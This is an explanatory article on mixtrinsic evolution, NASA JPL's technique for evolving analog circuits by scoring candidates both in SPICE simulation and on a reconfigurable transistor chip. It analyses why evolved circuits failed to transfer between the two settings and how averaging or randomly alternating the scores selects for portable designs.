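# Mixtrinsic evolution: scoring evolved circuits in simulation and on a chip

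## How circuits are evolved in a simulator or on a chip

Mixtrinsic evolution is a method for designing electronic circuits automatically. A computer program breeds a population of candidate circuits over many generations and scores them partly in a circuit simulator and partly on a reconfigurable chip. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) introduced the method and the word "mixtrinsic" in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*. All three worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

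Mixtrinsic evolution belongs to the field of evolvable hardware, which uses algorithms modelled on natural selection to design or reconfigure circuits. Until then, researchers had either scored every candidate circuit in a software simulator (extrinsic evolution) or configured every candidate on a physical chip and scored it by measurement (intrinsic evolution). The JPL group proposed mixtrinsic evolution, which uses both kinds of score, because circuits evolved in one setting often failed in the other.

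### Why a space laboratory wanted such circuits

Nobody can replace a failed part on a distant spacecraft. In *Evolvable Hardware*, Stoica considered missions lasting more than 100 years and argued that a circuit able to rearrange itself could keep working despite radiation, temperature swings and ageing, and could take on functions nobody had planned at launch. Stoica added that engineers on the ground have no accurate model of the hardware once it has left, which makes searching for a design on the spacecraft more attractive than sending one from Earth.

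The group tested the repair idea on physical chips. In *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2000) evolved an XNOR gate, whose output is high when its two inputs agree, on a pair of linked chips. They then forced individual switches between the chips to stay open or closed. For one of these faults, restarting evolution from the existing population produced a working circuit in 30 generations, half as many as starting from random circuits. They had chosen the faults, all in six known switches, and the algorithm ran on a workstation with no faults. They left open how a spacecraft would protect the system running the algorithm from the same damage.

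NASA and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the work. In *Toward Evolvable Hardware Chips*, Stoica thanked two summer interns: Carlos Salazar-Lazaro, who wrote most of the simulation software, and Wei-te Li, who did most of the chip design.

### The evolutionary loop

The JPL group used a genetic algorithm, the most common kind of evolutionary search. It begins with a population of random strings of 0s and 1s, called chromosomes, each of which describes one circuit. The testbed builds or simulates each circuit, applies a fixed set of test inputs and records the output.

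The program next reduces the recorded output to one number, the circuit's fitness. A common choice at JPL was the root-mean-square error. If the test has N points, the target output at point i is tᵢ and the circuit's output there is yᵢ, the error is

√[ (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − tᵢ)² ]

and a smaller error earns a higher fitness. In the 1999 experiments the usual target was a "Gaussian" circuit, whose output current traces a bell curve as the input voltage rises. On the chips, Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues, in *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*, sampled that curve at 30 points.

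Selection depends only on this number, so a circuit's behavior between the sampled points, at another temperature or at a higher frequency doesn't affect its survival unless the experimenters test those conditions. The scoring formula also affects how quickly evolution progresses. Stoica, Klimeck and colleagues (1999), in *Evolutionary Design of Electronic Devices and Circuits*, found that scoring circuits by plain distance from the target curve was much less efficient than using a weighted score based on a few features of the curve's shape.

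Once every circuit has a fitness, the program chooses parents. In tournament selection, it draws a few strings at random and keeps the fittest, so good circuits become parents more often but mediocre ones still have some chance. Crossover then combines two parents. If the strings 101100 and 010011 swap their tails after the third bit, the offspring are 101011 and 010100. In some runs the JPL group used uniform crossover, which picks each bit from one parent or the other at random. Mutation flips an occasional bit, introducing settings that neither parent had. The offspring form the next generation, usually with a few of the best circuits carried over unchanged, and the loop repeats until the output is close enough to the target or a set number of generations has passed.

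One of the runs on the chips had 1,000 strings in each generation and tournaments of 20. The crossover rate was 70 percent and the mutation rate was 4 percent. If the mutation rate applies to each bit separately, about one bit changes in a 24-bit string. The best 88 strings passed straight into the next generation.

### The JPL array

Intrinsic evolution needs a chip that software can rewire thousands of times. The smallest units in the reconfigurable chips sold in the late 1990s were logic gates or whole amplifiers. Stoica's group wanted the smallest unit to be a single transistor, because both digital and analog circuits are built from transistors. It designed a chip that it later called a field-programmable transistor array (FPTA).

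A transistor of the kind used here has three working terminals. The voltage on the gate controls how much current flows between the source and the drain. The first JPL cell holds eight of these transistors in four rows of two, stacked between the positive and negative supply. The upper four, P1 to P4, are P-type and the lower four, N5 to N8, are N-type, which respond to gate voltage in opposite directions. Twenty-four switches, S1 to S24, make or break the connections among them. Stoica and Salazar-Lazaro, in *Evolvable circuit with transistor-level reconfigurability*, NASA's patent on the cell, described the jobs these switches do:

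| What the switch joins | Switches |
|---|---|
| Gates of two transistors in the same row | S1, S9, S17, S24 |
| A transistor's gate to its own drain | S4, S13, S16, S23 |
| A transistor to the one below it | S2, S5, S10, S14, S19, S21 |
| A transistor's source to its own drain, bypassing it | S3, S7, S11, S12, S15, S20, S22 |
| Sources or drains of different transistors | S8, S18 |
| Terminals with no other direct link | S6 |

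The designers left out many possible connections. They aimed to allow most of the useful arrangements of eight transistors without lengthening the bit string to encode useless ones.

Each switch is made of an N-type and a P-type transistor, back to back. A closed switch has a resistance of tens of ohms, and an open one still leaks a little current through a resistance of millions or billions of ohms. Engineers can often ignore both effects in digital circuits, but the leak can matter a great deal in an analog circuit built from these transistors, because a gate draws almost no steady current and so even a very weak path can set its voltage. Some of the Gaussian circuits that evolved in simulation contained transistors whose gates had no closed connection to anything. A human designer would treat this as a mistake, but the circuits worked because of the leaks. Stoica and colleagues concluded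 that the cell is better thought of as 32 transistors than as eight transistors joined by 24 switches.

### From a bit string to a circuit

The code is as direct as it could be. Each switch has one control bit, as Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Design of Smart Analog Circuits*, put it, so 24 bits describe a cell. A 1 closes the switch and a 0 opens it. Take this string, made up here as an illustration, with its bits in order from S1 to S24:

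1001 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000

The first bit closes S1, which connects the gates of P1 and P2. The fourth closes S4, which connects P1's gate to its own drain. All the other switches are open. The two transistors form a current mirror, a standard building block of analog design. Both have their sources on the positive supply, and they share a gate voltage. If an outside source draws 10 microamps through P1, the gate voltage settles at the level that lets P1 pass that current, and P2, if it is the same size, supplies about 10 microamps to anything attached to its drain.

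For a simulated test, the software writes the same 24 settings into a netlist, a text description of the circuit, and represents each switch as a low or high resistance. For a test on the chip, it sends the bits to the physical switches.

If a mutation flips the fourth bit to 0, S4 opens, and the joined gates of P1 and P2 no longer have a closed path to anything else in the cell. Their voltage would be undefined in an ideal circuit, but in practice leakage sets it, so the circuit's behaviour depends on resistances that the designer of a textbook current mirror never has to consider.

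With 24 switches there are 2²⁴ on/off settings, or 16,777,216, which is a small number for circuit design. A run of 1,000 strings for 30 generations tests at most 30,000 of them, under 0.2 percent. The search was easier because good solutions were close to each other. The unusual Gaussian circuits that the group had found by 1999 differed from the human design by only two to four switches. But the number of settings grows quickly with more switches. Two linked cells with four connecting switches take 52 bits and have about 4.5 quadrillion settings.

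### The testbed and its speed

The simulated half of the testbed ran SPICE, the standard family of programs that simulate circuits from mathematical models of their components. SPICE solves the equations for every voltage and current in the netlist, which is slow when a search needs tens of thousands of simulations. The group therefore ran many copies at once on a 256-processor Hewlett-Packard supercomputer at Caltech. A public-domain genetic algorithm package distributed the candidate circuits and collected their scores.

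For the physical tests, JPL had chips made with one copy of the cell on each and mounted four of them on a test board, which let it test four candidates at once. Signal generators supplied the inputs. Data-acquisition boards digitised the outputs and passed them to a PC running LabView, a commercial package for controlling instruments.

A simulated run for the Gaussian circuit took about 20 minutes on average, usually on 64 of the 256 processors. The same job took about two days on a single workstation of the time. Stoica had expected the chips to finish the job in around five seconds. The first chip runs, reported in April 1999, were no faster than the supercomputer because communication through LabView slowed them down. By July the group was measuring 1,000 circuits in 8.25 seconds on the four chips, or about 120 a second. The Gaussian circuit appeared within 20 to 30 generations of 1,000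 circuits, so a successful search took three or four minutes.

At that rate, the four chips could have measured every possible setting of a single cell in about 38 hours, so evolution was convenient but not necessary. It was necessary for two cells, because testing every setting would take more than a million years.

Stoica and colleagues also claimed larger speedups for hardware. For example, one converter's response is ready in 10 microseconds on a chip, against a second or more in SPICE, a ratio of 100,000. The gap was much narrower in the throughput JPL achieved. In later two-cell simulations, Stoica evolved a population of 128 circuits for 400 generations in about 15 minutes on 16 processors, or about 57 circuits a second. The four chips were about twice as fast, but on the simpler one-cell task. Some of the shortfall came from the data-acquisition equipment, and the group expected to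 gain another factor of ten by improving it. The circuit's Gaussian output also began to weaken when the input ramps exceeded 1 kilohertz, so the group estimated that they could reliably test about 1,000 circuits a second before they would have to add chips in parallel.

A simulated circuit's fitness depends on how closely the modelled switches and transistors match the fabricated ones, but not on the other candidates tested. Candidates on a chip run one after another on the same silicon. Stoica and colleagues warned that charge left over from one test can alter the next circuit's behaviour, and that some configurations may overstress the chip and damage it. Fitness measured on a chip can therefore depend on which circuit ran before, as well as on the instruments.

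## Circuits that worked in only one setting

Before 1999, few researchers could test the same evolved circuit both in a simulator and on a chip. Those who evolved circuits in simulation often had no programmable chip that could implement them, especially if the circuits were analog. Those who evolved circuits on commercial chips had little access to models of the chips, because manufacturers often kept them private. Stoica and colleagues said this was why the portability problem had only recently become apparent. JPL had designed its own array, so it could send the same 24-bit string to both SPICE and the chip and compare the outputs.

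### The bell-curve experiments

In 1999 Stoica and colleagues evolved the Gaussian circuit separately in each setting. The simulated runs had populations of 50 to 512 circuits and lasted 50 or 100 generations. Some produced the same circuit that a human had designed for the array. Others produced close variants, including one in which three transistors (P2, P4 and N8) had unconnected, or "floating", gates.

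The chip runs of July 1999 used 1,000 circuits per generation and took 20 to 30 generations to succeed. The runs Stoica described in April used a population of 100 and took 200 to 300 generations. Both required 20,000 to 30,000 measurements, so population size probably explains nearly all of the difference in generations.

The group also evolved an inverter on the chip. An inverter's output is low when its input is high, and high when its input is low. At the time, the testbed could vary only one input, which ruled out two-input gates. Stoica and colleagues compared the inverter's output with the target for inputs from 0 to 5 volts. They did not describe simulating the inverter, so it is evidence that a digital function could evolve on the chip, but not that the circuit would also work in simulation.

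For the Gaussian circuit, the researchers tested solutions from each setting in the other. Of the simulated solutions they loaded onto the chip, only the human design produced the bell curve. Circuits that produced the curve on the chip, including four whose measured responses they published, did not produce it in SPICE.

The circuits evolved in simulation and on the chip also had different switch settings, which suggested to the group that different physical effects were producing the curve. This would be weak evidence by itself, because the simulated and measured runs differed in population size and often in scoring formula, and separate runs of a genetic algorithm can end at different solutions. Loading the same bit string into both the simulator and the chip is a much better test, because the circuit's description stays fixed.

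### How many of them failed

Stoica and colleagues described the outcome in two ways in the same paper. According to the abstract, "only a fraction" of the simulated solutions proved valid on the chip. According to section 6.1, the rediscovered human design was the only one they had tested that did. The two statements can both be true if the human design is the fraction. Alternatively, the abstract may have been written after the section, which repeats a passage from Stoica's April paper almost word for word. The conclusion in April was that the simulated solutions "were not validated" on the chip, and the group may have tested more circuits by July.

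Its later summaries were milder. In 2000 Stoica and colleagues wrote that some simulated solutions failed on the chip and many chip solutions failed in simulation. In 2004 Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues wrote in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* that moving circuits from simulation to programmable hardware had worked only in some situations.

None of these accounts includes a count. In 1999 the group wrote only of "the few of them that were tested" and added that other circuits might exist that worked in both settings. One circuit that works in SPICE and fails on the chip shows that exploits occur, but a few such circuits cannot show how often. Suppose the group had tested five simulated solutions and all five had failed. If the true success rate is p and the five are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5 percent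 until p reaches about 45 percent. Five failures out of five would therefore be compatible with almost half of all such solutions working on the chip. The real circuits were not independent, because the unusual ones were all close variants of the human design and may have failed for the same reason.

The search that produced these circuits also favours circuits that the model overrates. If SPICE wrongly gives a high score to one circuit in a thousand, a run that scores 20,000 different circuits will include about 20 such circuits, and selection will keep them and breed from them. Where good circuits are rare, the overrated ones can outnumber them, so the failure rate among the winners can be much higher than the model's error rate for circuits in general.

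In the abstract, Stoica and colleagues concluded that only evolution directly in hardware "appears to guarantee a valid solution". In the body of the paper, they limited their doubts about simulation to this array and a model of limited accuracy. The narrower claim fits the evidence better. A circuit that scored well on a chip works on that chip under those test conditions, more or less by definition, but its score doesn't show that it would work on any other chip.

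### Moving circuits to other silicon

Stoica and colleagues noticed no significant differences when they put the same circuit on different chips, and they found the evolved circuits robust on other chips made in the same fabrication lot. In these experiments, then, the simulation model differed from the chips more than the chips differed from each other.

They published no figures for this comparison, and the testbed may have helped circuits transfer between chips. It tested candidates on four chips at a time, so a string that survived for several generations could have been tested on more than one. Selection would then have worked against circuits that suited only one chip. Chips from one lot also share much of their manufacturing history, which makes transfer between them easier. By 2004 Stoica and colleagues were warning that evolution on a chip can exploit parasitic effects (unintended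 electrical effects of the chip's layout and materials) and that these vary even within a lot. A group in Heidelberg tested transfer between chips on its own array.

Thompson's 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* had already shown that a circuit evolved on one part of a chip could perform worse on another. At the University of Sussex, Thompson evolved a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one, using a 10-by-10 corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of reconfigurable logic cells. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the circuit that had been fittest lost about 7 percent of its score. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

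The FPGA circuit had no clock, so it could measure time only by the physical behaviour of its components, which varies slightly across a chip. JPL's Gaussian circuit moved more easily, perhaps because its target was steady-state and involved no timing.

Thompson found that his circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the chip had experienced during evolution. Its output began to flicker for a small fraction of the time when a light bulb heated the chip to 43°C, or when open windows cooled it to 23.5°C. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, makes the circuit sound more fragile than this, stating that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter later tested evolved circuits for sensitivity to temperature and to relocation on the chip in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic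 Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021). *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a repeat of the tone experiment on a current device.

### Why the model and the chip disagreed

In 2000 Stoica and colleagues sorted the possible causes of a mismatch into three groups: differences between the model and the real hardware, limits of the simulator, and limits of the measurements. They did not estimate how much each contributed.

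A model can be wrong because someone simplified it to make SPICE run faster, or because the chip's manufacturer did not disclose enough about the fabrication process. It can also become outdated, because temperature, radiation and operating conditions can change the hardware after someone has characterised it. Stored charge can also keep draining after a test ends.

In the 1999 experiments the switches are an obvious suspect, since the group represented them in SPICE as resistors. Take a made-up case in which an N-type transistor's gate connects to nothing except two open switches, one leading to a 5-volt supply and the other to ground. If the model gives each switch a resistance of 10 billion ohms, the gate settles halfway, at 2.5 volts. Suppose the real switches leak unequally, with 45 billion ohms on the supply side and 5 billion on the ground side. The gate then settles at

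5 × 5 / (45 + 5) = 0.5 volts

This kind of transistor starts to conduct at roughly 0.7 volts, so it is on in the simulator and off on the chip. The same error would hardly matter if one of the switches were closed, because a path of a few tens of ohms would carry far more current than any leak.

In another set of simulations, Stoica and colleagues started with a resistance of 2 million ohms for a closed switch and 20 million for an open one, then gradually lowered the first to tens of ohms and raised the second to tens of billions. The search was about ten times as efficient as with fixed on/off switches, but the best circuits responded differently from one generation to the next even when their bits had not changed. The group thought that circuits that used intermediate resistances might be more sensitive to drift.

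The simulator can also fail when the model is accurate. SPICE finds the voltages in a circuit by successive approximation, which sometimes does not converge. Stoica and colleagues noted that a person can sometimes help by adjusting values, but that is hardly practical for every candidate in an automated search. SPICE may also need the initial charge on each isolated gate, and it cannot solve the equations if that charge is unknown.

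For the bell curve, the group avoided some of this by using SPICE's DC analysis, which calculates a steady state and ignores time. On the chip, the input was a ramp, and a gate that charges slowly through a leak might not reach its steady-state voltage before the measurement ended. The two tests could therefore disagree even with perfect models of the switches.

Measurement adds errors unrelated to the design. The output may still be settling when the instruments sample it, or it may lag behind the input by an amount the software does not allow for. Connecting an instrument loads the circuit and can alter the voltage being measured. The signal generators and converters also introduce distortions. The chip may still hold charge from the previous candidate.

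### How leftover charge can hide a bad circuit

Stoica and colleagues found that some circuits, particularly those with floating gates, performed well in the rapid sequence of tests during evolution but less well when tested alone under static conditions.

A floating gate can produce this result because it stores charge. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the rest of the transistor, and together they form a small capacitor. If the gate's only connection is a leak to ground with resistance R, and its capacitance is C, a starting voltage V₀ decays as

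V(t) = V₀ e^(−t/RC)

With illustrative values of 50 billion ohms for R and 1 picofarad for C, RC is 50 milliseconds. If the previous candidate connected the gate to a 3-volt signal and the new one leaves it floating, the gate takes about 73 milliseconds to fall to 0.7 volts, the level at which the transistor stops conducting.

By July 1999, JPL could test each batch of four circuits in about 33 milliseconds. At the end of such a test, the gate in the example is still at about 1.55 volts, so the transistor has conducted throughout. If the target curve needs it to conduct, the circuit earns a high fitness. If an engineer later loads the same bit string onto a chip that has been idle for a second, the gate has practically no voltage left, so the transistor stays off and the circuit fails.

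A circuit that depends on charge left by the circuit tested before it can keep scoring well in later generations, even when it follows a different circuit. The circuits in a population grow more alike as evolution proceeds, so each may receive much the same leftover charge every time.

Thompson guarded against this problem by triggering the FPGA's hardware reset before each test to clear any conditions left by earlier circuits. His tests also lasted five seconds each, much longer than JPL's.

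Stored charge can distort a test result even when no other candidate was tested first. A NAND gate's output should be low only when both inputs are high. In 2004 Stoica and colleagues described NAND gates that worked only if the inputs switched faster than the charge drained away. One gave the correct output in a simulation lasting microseconds but the wrong output in a simulation lasting seconds.

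The order of the test inputs can also hide a slow discharge. Stoica and colleagues evolved an OR gate, whose output should be high when at least one input is high, by testing the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order. The correct output starts low, rises once and stays high, so it never had to fall during evolution. When the group later tried the other transitions, the output fell very slowly.

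### What each kind of failure costs

A circuit that works only in simulation is no use to anyone who needs hardware. Stoica and colleagues argued that a circuit that works only on the chip is hard to trust beyond the conditions of its original test, because engineers cannot use a simulator to explore its behaviour there. The group called such a circuit a "point design" and wanted "domain-wide" designs that would work across a range of temperatures, supply voltages and radiation levels. The direct solution would be to test every candidate over the whole range, but the group thought the cost made this practical only in simple cases, especially for space and military qualification.

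Thompson had proposed scoring each candidate on about ten FPGAs from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips would run in parallel, so the extra tests would not slow evolution. Stoica and colleagues objected that a circuit that worked on those chips might still fail on another, and that nobody could analyse it in software without an accurate model. They wanted circuits that engineers could simulate as well as build, so they proposed using the simulator and the chip together during evolution.

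## How the two scores are mixed and what each rule selects for

Stoica first set out the idea in a JPL technology report of July 1999. Its title, as Stoica and colleagues cited it the following year, refers to "a mixed population of candidate solutions", with some scored in software and some in reconfigurable hardware. Also in July 1999, the group presented its failed transfers at a workshop in Pasadena and argued for evolving circuits directly in hardware. JPL could therefore respond to these failures either by dropping the simulator or by keeping it and adding the chip as a second test.

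The group presented the method under its present name in April 2000, at a conference on evolvable systems in Edinburgh. The title of the 1999 report fits only complementary evaluation, in which each candidate is scored either in simulation or on the chip. By 2000 the group was also describing combined evaluation, in which each candidate is scored in both. NASA described the method to a wider engineering readership in an August 2002 Tech Brief, Mobility Engineering's *Mixtrinsic Evolutionary Synthesis of Electronic Circuits* (2002).

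### Earlier ways of scoring a circuit more than once

Other researchers had already scored circuits under several conditions to stop evolution from relying on one of them. Conventional optimisation typically assumes ideal component values, as Horrocks and Khalifa (1996) noted in *Evolutionary design of analogue electronic circuits; current status*, whereas real components vary. In another paper that year, on parasitic effects, they accounted for manufacturing variation by averaging a circuit's scores under many such variations to get its fitness. A circuit that needs one exact set of component values does well in one of these tests and badly in the others, so its average is low. In 2004, Stoica and colleagues credited Horrocks with being the first to use this method.

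Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, applied the same idea to physical chips. The JPL group later described this proposal in two different ways. In its 2004 account, circuits were scored on several chips, which resembles combined evaluation. In its 2000 account, different circuits in a run went to different chips, or to different areas of one chip, which is closer to complementary evaluation.

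Therefore, neither mixing rule was entirely new. JPL's contribution was to make one of the test settings a software model, so that engineers could simulate the resulting circuits as well as build them.

Other researchers continued to work on robustness in physical hardware alongside JPL. Thompson and Layzell's *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000) directly follows the mixtrinsic evolution paper in the Edinburgh proceedings.

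### Combined evaluation

Combined evaluation changes only the scoring step of the genetic algorithm. In each generation, the program does the following:

1. It writes a candidate's bit string into a netlist, runs SPICE and calculates a fitness, f_sim, from the simulated output.
2. It loads the same string onto the chip, applies the test inputs and calculates a fitness, f_chip, from the measured output.
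3. It merges the two into one fitness, F = w·f_sim + (1 − w)·f_chip, where the weight w lies between 0 and 1.
4. Once every candidate has a value of F, it chooses parents and breeds the next generation as usual.

Stoica and colleagues used a simple average in their experiments, so w was 1/2. They mentioned adjustable weights as an option.

An average lets a high score in one setting make up for a low score in the other. The table compares averaging the two scores, multiplying them, and taking the lower one for three made-up circuits, with scores from 0 to 1.

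| Illustrative circuit | f_sim | f_chip | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better in simulation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| B: the same in both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| C: works only in simulation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Circuit A beats circuit B under the average and narrowly under the product, but loses to it under the minimum. Circuit C loses to B under all three rules, but its average of 0.50 still beats that of any circuit that scores 0.4 in both settings, and most circuits may be that poor early in a run. Averaging therefore penalises circuits that exploit only one setting, but it doesn't require a circuit to work in both.

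The average is least reliable when portable circuits are rare or mediocre. Only a circuit with perfect scores in both settings can average 1.0, so if evolution finds one, it outscores every exploit. If the best portable circuit scores 0.9 in both, a circuit with a perfect simulated score needs more than 0.8 on the chip to overtake it, and a circuit that good may be usable anyway.

Changing the weight w doesn't solve the problem, because no single value puts B ahead of both A and its mirror image, a circuit that scores 0.5 in simulation and 1.0 on the chip. B scores higher than A only if w is below 0.4, when the chip score counts for more, but it scores higher than the mirror image only if w is above 0.6.

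The minimum ranks B above A and C, but it gives the search less guidance. If a circuit scores 0.6 in simulation and 0.2 on the chip, a mutation that raises the simulated score to 0.9 leaves the minimum at 0.2, even if it's a useful step towards a good design. The product increases with that mutation and is still zero for circuit C, so it's a reasonable compromise, although it would not have changed the order of A and B.

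The scale of the individual scores also matters. Khalifa and Horrocks (2000), in *Analog Circuits Design Automation Tool Using Genetic Algorithms*, defined a filter's fitness as the reciprocal of its squared error, partly because this spreads out the scores of nearly perfect circuits. Suppose an experimenter averaged such fitnesses across simulation and chip. A circuit with a squared error of 0.01 in simulation and 0.5 on the chip would have fitnesses of 100 and 2, which average 51. A circuit with a squared error of 0.05 in both would average only 20, although its squared error on the chip is ten times smaller.

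Averaging the errors before taking the reciprocal reverses the result, giving about 3.9 for the first circuit and 20 for the second. Stoica and colleagues did not print the full formula for the two scores they averaged, so it's unclear how much a poor chip score counted against a circuit in their runs.

### Complementary evaluation

Complementary evaluation gives each candidate one test per generation and relies on later generations to supply the other:

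1. For each candidate, the program draws a random number. With probability P it tests the circuit on the chip, and otherwise it tests the circuit in SPICE.
2. It uses that single score as the circuit's fitness.
3. It compares all the candidates with one another, whichever test they took, and breeds the next generation.
4. It draws again for every circuit in the new generation.

In the experiments, P was 1/2. Stoica and colleagues also allowed for a fixed schedule instead of the random draw, and for a P that changes during the run.

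The rule is closely related to the average. A circuit's score F equals f_chip with probability P and f_sim with probability 1 − P, so its mean is

E[F] = P·f_chip + (1 − P)·f_sim

which is the combined score with w = 1 − P. For the variance, let d = f_chip − f_sim. A chip score differs from the mean by (1 − P)d and a simulated score differs from it by −Pd. Squaring these distances and weighting them by their probabilities gives

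Var(F) = P(1 − P)²d² + (1 − P)P²d² = P(1 − P)(f_chip − f_sim)²

If a circuit scores the same in both settings, its score has no variance. Otherwise, the variance grows with the square of the gap between the two scores. At P = 1/2, the standard deviation is half the gap. Circuit A in the table has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, while circuit B scores 0.70 every time.

Two rules with the same mean score can select differently, because selection depends on which circuit scores higher in a particular generation. A always beats B under combined evaluation, but wins only half of their direct comparisons under complementary evaluation with P = 1/2. Extra copies help A, because it needs only one copy to be evaluated in simulation to win. In a tournament with four copies of A and any number of copies of B, A loses only if all four of its copies are evaluated on the chip, which has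 a probability of 1/16.

Complementary evaluation also compares simulated scores directly with measured ones. Suppose noise in the instruments lowers every chip score by 0.05. Combined evaluation with equal weights lowers every candidate's score by 0.025 and leaves their order unchanged. Under complementary evaluation, the circuits that happen to be scored in simulation gain a 0.05 advantage unrelated to their design.

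### How an exploit can avoid the test it would fail

In 2004 Stoica and colleagues wrote that, as circuits switched between software and hardware over the generations, solutions that were poor in either "would be eliminated". For a single circuit, this is likely. At P = 1/2, a simulator-only exploit such as circuit C has a (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, chance of being scored only in simulation for five generations in a row.

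But a circuit with a high score usually leaves copies. If the population contains five copies of C, the probability that at least one of them is not tested on the chip in a given generation is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 31/32. That copy scores 1.0 and can become a parent many times. If selection brings the number back to five after every generation, the exploit survives five generations with probability (31/32)⁵, or about 85 percent.

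Selection can replace the lost copies if it favours the top score strongly enough. Let m be the average number of unchanged copies that an exploit leaves when it is scored in the simulator, and suppose it leaves none when it is scored on the chip. Each copy then leaves (1 − P)m copies on average. A rare exploit tends to spread if this number is above 1, so at P = 1/2, m must be above 2.

The 1999 chip run, which used 1,000 strings and tournaments of 20, gives a rough idea of m, though the mixtrinsic runs were much smaller and may have used different settings. A string with the only top score would win about 18 of the 912 tournaments that filled the next generation. If the 4 percent mutation rate applied to each bit, about 11 percent of its offspring would undergo neither crossover nor mutation. That makes about two unchanged copies, and the string itself would pass straight into the next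 generation as a third. With m near 3, a simulator-only exploit could spread from a single copy. Its growth would slow as the copies began to compete with one another, but the chip tests alone would not remove it.

Raising P makes it harder for simulator-only exploits to spread and easier for chip-only ones. Chip-only exploits spread when Pm is above 1, and simulator-only exploits spread when (1 − P)m is above 1. These two quantities add up to m, so when selection is strong enough that m is above 2, at least one of them must be above 1 and no value of P suppresses both kinds of exploit.

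The remedy that takes the least work is to test the final circuits in both settings. This exposes any exploit that has survived, but the search effort spent on it is still wasted. Another is to test the whole population in the simulator in one generation and on the chip in the next. Every copy of an exploit is then tested within two generations in the setting where it fails, and the program never compares a simulated score with a measured one. The exploit could still be selected if it had displaced every better circuit before that test.

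The program could also store a circuit's earlier scores, so that a failure in one round still counts after a lucky draw in a later one. NASA's later patent, *Evolutionary technique for automated synthesis of electronic circuits*, applies the two rules to mixtures of software models and includes this option. It covers comparing the scores a circuit earned under different models in different rounds, and keeping the circuit only if all of them are superior.

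### What each rule costs

The mixtrinsic experiments used 30 candidates for 30 generations, so each run had 900 places to score. If the program tests every circuit afresh in every generation, the rules need these numbers of tests:

| Rule | Simulations | Chip tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Intrinsic | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Combined | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Complementary, P = 1/2 | about 450 | about 450 | 900 |

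Combined evaluation needs twice as many tests as complementary evaluation, although it could avoid some by storing the scores of circuits that pass unchanged into the next generation. With the same 1,800 tests, complementary evaluation could run for 60 generations or use 60 candidates. Stoica and colleagues ran both rules for 30 generations, so their experiments do not show which would do better with the same number of tests.

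The time each test takes matters more than the number of tests. Suppose a simulation takes one second and a chip test takes a hundredth of a second. Combined evaluation then takes 909 seconds if the tests run one after another, or about 900 if they run at the same time. Complementary evaluation takes about 455 seconds at P = 1/2 and 98 at P = 0.9. This is why the group suggested a high value of P when the chip is faster.

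However, P also determines what evolution selects for. At P = 0.9, a circuit's expected fitness is 90 percent chip score and 10 percent simulated score. A chip-only exploit that scores 1.0 on the chip and 0 in simulation has an expected fitness of 0.9 and a 59 percent chance of going five generations without being simulated. The time saved comes from skipping simulator tests, which are supposed to make the circuit work in simulation. Combined evaluation doesn't have this conflict, because the experimenter can choose w without changing the number of tests.

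The conflict gets worse as circuits grow. Stoica and colleagues noted in 2004 that SPICE's running time scales badly with the number of connection points in a circuit. The time for a chip test rises much less, so larger circuits make a high P more attractive. A low P is more attractive when the physical test is the slow or expensive part, and later researchers tried to reduce the number of physical tests by learning to estimate which candidates would transfer from simulation.

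### The argument for portability

Stoica and colleagues argued that selecting on both scores eliminates circuits that rely on hardware properties missing from the model. Engineers can then analyse the surviving circuits in software, including under conditions not tested during evolution. These circuits are also more likely to work on other chips, because they don't depend on unmodelled properties of one chip. The group expected them to agree better with common design rules and, if they were novel, to be easier to patent, since they would not depend on a particular fabrication process.

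The claim about elimination assumes that selection requires circuits to succeed both in simulation and on the chip. Neither averaging the two scores nor drawing one at random guarantees this. Even a circuit that scores well in both settings may work for different reasons in each.

A circuit might work only if an N-type transistor with a floating gate conducts. In SPICE, two equal leaks hold the gate at 2.5 volts. On the chip, charge left by an earlier test holds it at 1.5 volts. The transistor starts to conduct at about 0.7 volts, so the output is correct in both cases. But on the chip the circuit depends on leftover charge, which the model leaves out. Selection removes circuits whose scores suffer from unmodelled effects, but it cannot remove a circuit when such an effect leaves both scores high.

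This kind of coincidence is more likely when the target is a logic gate than when it is a bell curve. In a logic gate, many different internal voltages can turn a transistor fully on or off and produce the same output. Two different mechanisms would have to agree much more closely to trace the same bell curve at 30 points. A match on a more demanding target is therefore better evidence that the model and the chip are working the same way.

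The group called the ability to analyse a circuit in software the method's greatest advantage. A simulator shows internal voltages that are hard to measure on a chip, which helps engineers look for floating gates. They can also easily repeat a test at many temperatures and supply voltages. These analyses are of little use if the circuit fails in SPICE even at room temperature, so matching gives engineers a starting point that intrinsic evolution often does not.

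It doesn't establish that the model stays accurate under other conditions. The group lists temperature and radiation among the reasons a chip may drift from its model, and a spacecraft engineer would most want to explore those same conditions. In 2004 Stoica and colleagues wrote that nobody can reliably assume anything about a circuit's performance outside the points tested during evolution. A simulation at −100°C is useful as a prediction, but someone still has to check it on a cold chip. The 2000 paper went too far in calling software analysis the only way to gain confidence in an evolved circuit, because tests on many chips and at many temperatures also increase confidence.

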